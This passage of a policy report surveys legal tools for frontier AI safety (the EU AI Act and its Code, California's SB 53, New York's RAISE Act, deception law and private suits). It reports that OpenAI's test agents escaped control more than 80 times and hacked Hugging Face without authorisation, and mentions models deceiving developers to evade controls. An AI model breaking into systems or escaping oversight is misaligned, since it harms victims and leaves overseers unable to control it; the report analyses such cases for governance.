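| The EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The European Commission | Breaches of the Act's duties for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The power to fine began in August 2026 |
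| Laws on deception | The FTC and state attorneys general; shareholders in securities cases | Misleading claims about safety | $2,500 per violation in California, $10,000 in Florida | Both states have sued OpenAI |
| General law, in private lawsuits | People or organisations that the conduct has injured | Unlawful conduct such as hacking | Damages or a court order | A nonprofit has sued over the Hugging Face attack |

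### Laws that make companies follow their own rules

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law.

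| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main targets | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same, plus filings with the state |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
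| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle severe risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No section of its own; general labour law applies |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* |

In both states, a large developer must follow its framework as well as publish it. Under SB 53, the framework must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also cover safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the dangers of models the company uses only internally. But the company chooses its own thresholds, and SB 53 does not require it to stop if a model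 crosses one.

Earlier versions of both laws went further. SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when New York's legislature first passed it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York dropped its ban when it replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes. California's legislators were fairly open about the limits of what remained, writing in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that they intended "to create more transparency".

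New York may eventually require more, because the RAISE Act lets a new state office write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

### What SB 53 would and would not catch

Developers in California must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That category applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased, and whether the attack met those conditions is open to argument.

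The whistleblower protection is also narrow, though useful. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation of SB 53 to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring may have qualified, depending on their jobs and how serious the danger was. The protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee fired for talking to METR would probably need protection under another law.

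The internal channel may matter more. Large developers must share the reports it receives with their directors at least once a quarter, which could let OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee hear directly from employees.

The first public test of the duty to follow a framework came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, as reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had committed to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any risk tiers for them.

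OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning about all summer. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. Outsiders cannot check this, but the attorney general could demand the records.

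Under a purely voluntary policy, the complaint would have led only to embarrassing press. SB 53 lets the attorney general, but no one else, take it to court. The penalty is small, however. Even if a court found three violations and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would pay $3 million.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union put the main duties in a law and used a voluntary code to fill in the details. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models, share information with companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce systemic risks, protect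 it against theft and report serious incidents.

The AI Act's requirement to "reduce such risks" is vague, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice for the Commission with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that refuse must convince the Commission in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

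Meta is still bound by the Act despite its refusal, whereas a company that declines to sign the White House accord has no obligations under it.

The European code's safety chapter also requires a framework. Companies define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, but they must consider four dangers, the same four that OpenAI used in its Frontier Governance Framework. The code therefore seems to have shaped a document that California's attorney general can enforce.

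The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A fine within the first four months would have been surprising, because the Commission must first gather evidence and hear from the company. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

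On paper, this is the strongest of the four kinds of law because it has the largest fines and lets the regulator reject a company's view of what is safe enough. But it applies to models that companies place on the European market, and it is unclear how far it covers experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face.

### Misleading claims about safety

A company can get into legal trouble over its safety claims without breaking an AI law. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and most states have similar laws. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

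Facebook's case shows how a voluntary promise can become legally binding. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled by accepting an order that required a privacy programme and regular outside assessments, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The assessments were less effective, as the accounting firm PwC approved Facebook's privacy controls for a period in which Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users.

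It is much harder to sue over a vague promise. Suppose a developer makes these three statements:

- "We take safety seriously." No fact could prove this false, and courts generally treat such language as puffery, which no sensible person relies on.
- "We will pause if our safeguards are not ready." If the company later carries on, it has broken its word, but a plaintiff would usually have to show that it never meant to keep it.
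- "We monitor all our tests." If the monitor was off that day, the statement was false.

Ethics codes tend to be statements of aspiration. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the standards of conduct he had promoted. The judges considered such a code inherently aspirational.

California's case against OpenAI relies on claims closer to the third statement. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, 2026. A year earlier, he had announced concessions from OpenAI that he said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant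 oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies.

Bonta's case was the first big state case over a frontier developer's loss of control. He brought it under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not directly under SB 53, the much newer statute written for such companies. The older laws have some advantages for him, because unfair competition law covers misleading statements of any kind and a nuisance claim lets him ask a judge to make OpenAI fix a danger to the public whatever it had promised.

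The investigation has also produced information that no voluntary body had published. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta still accuses the company of stonewalling, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state with legal powers is struggling to find out what happened, and an auditor without them would have less chance of doing so.

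Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The first paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads, in full, "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In late September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If the judge agreed, outside evaluation would become compulsory for OpenAI.

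Washington may be less interested in this approach. Although the FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, Duball pointed out that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Securities law will matter more as developers list on the stock market. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in the document a company files to sell its shares, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Companies respond by filling these documents with warnings. Duball reported that Anthropic's prospectus mentions "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Investor suits also compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price, which is a poor measure of the harm to anyone else.

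The law on deception has the side effect of rewarding companies for saying little. It would be almost impossible to sue over the Dumfries House Principles, whereas a developer that describes its monitoring in detail gives its opponents something to check. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish details and forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

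### The private suit over Hugging Face

On September 29, the day of the White House accord, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. LASST is suing on its own behalf, although Duball describes the case as a class action. It seeks an injunction forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, but no damages, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

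LASST's case combines three California laws:

1. The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act prohibits knowingly entering a computer system, or causing someone to enter it, without permission. LASST says OpenAI did this through its agents.
2. The Unfair Competition Law allows private plaintiffs to sue over unlawful business conduct, but only if they have lost money or property themselves.
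3. A law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

LASST's claim that it was injured is an obvious weak point, since the agents did not hack LASST. LASST argues that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. This argument has some support, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

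The word "knowingly" may be a bigger obstacle. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, and OpenAI can reply that it never knew they were inside Hugging Face. In its complaint, LASST tries to counter this by showing how much OpenAI did know. The company ran the tests without the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking, and resumed them in July after taking a compromised internal tool offline. Whether that amounts to knowingly causing a break-in is a new question, and it is too early in the case for an answer.

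Hugging Face would have a much simpler claim. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead because the "obvious potential plaintiff" was not acting, for what he called structural reasons. Private lawsuits depend on victims who are willing to sue, and a company that works with the leading developers may have good reasons not to.

The suit does not depend on any promise by OpenAI, but much of its evidence comes from voluntary work, namely OpenAI's own technical report and an independent report by METR. Outside evaluation therefore has more power than it appears to have, because a court can act on findings that the company ignores. The use of these reports as evidence also gives developers a reason to publish less, unless a law requires them to publish.

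### One promise, from company policy to statute

The promise to publish a safety framework and follow it has come further than any other in the industry.

1. In 2023 Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which nobody outside the company could enforce.
2. The Seoul pledge of 2024 added a deadline and a wider audience, but no penalty.
3. In 2025 the EU's Code made a framework part of how signatories show that they obey the AI Act. A regulator could now question its contents.
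4. In January 2026 SB 53 made publishing a framework and following it a legal duty in California. A company that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

At each step the company kept the right to propose its own thresholds and to rewrite its rules, and only in Europe can a regulator reject the thresholds. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, but it would not have prevented the removal. Even if the promise had been part of Anthropic's legal framework, the company would only have had to publish and justify the change.

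Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California, and OpenAI similarly has one document for regulators and another that it calls the foundation of its approach. This division probably suits the companies, because they can put cautious commitments in the document a state can enforce and ambitious ones in the document they can abandon.

SB 53 requires the paperwork that companies had promised, but it contains nothing like the Seoul pledge to hold back a model that is too dangerous. That pledge gains legal force only if a company chooses to write it into its own framework.

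### Attempts to override state laws

Federal politicians have been trying to override state AI laws since before SB 53 existed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

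An executive order can direct government lawyers to challenge a state's law in court, but it cannot repeal that law. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of the administration's moves on these grounds, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reported in late November (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Congress could override state laws. The most detailed attempt is a draft released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, outsiders would audit OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's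 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Safety advocates need not oppose every such trade. Compulsory audits every six months could easily be better than SB 53's requirement that companies follow rules they wrote themselves, if the auditors were independent and someone had to act on their findings. Overriding SB 53 without replacing it would be much worse, because the frameworks would become voluntary promises again.

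Congress has not overridden state AI laws, so SB 53 is still in force and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the day after the first deadlines under the White House accord. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) considers a federal standard more likely since the November midterms, but the patchwork of state laws will remain for now.
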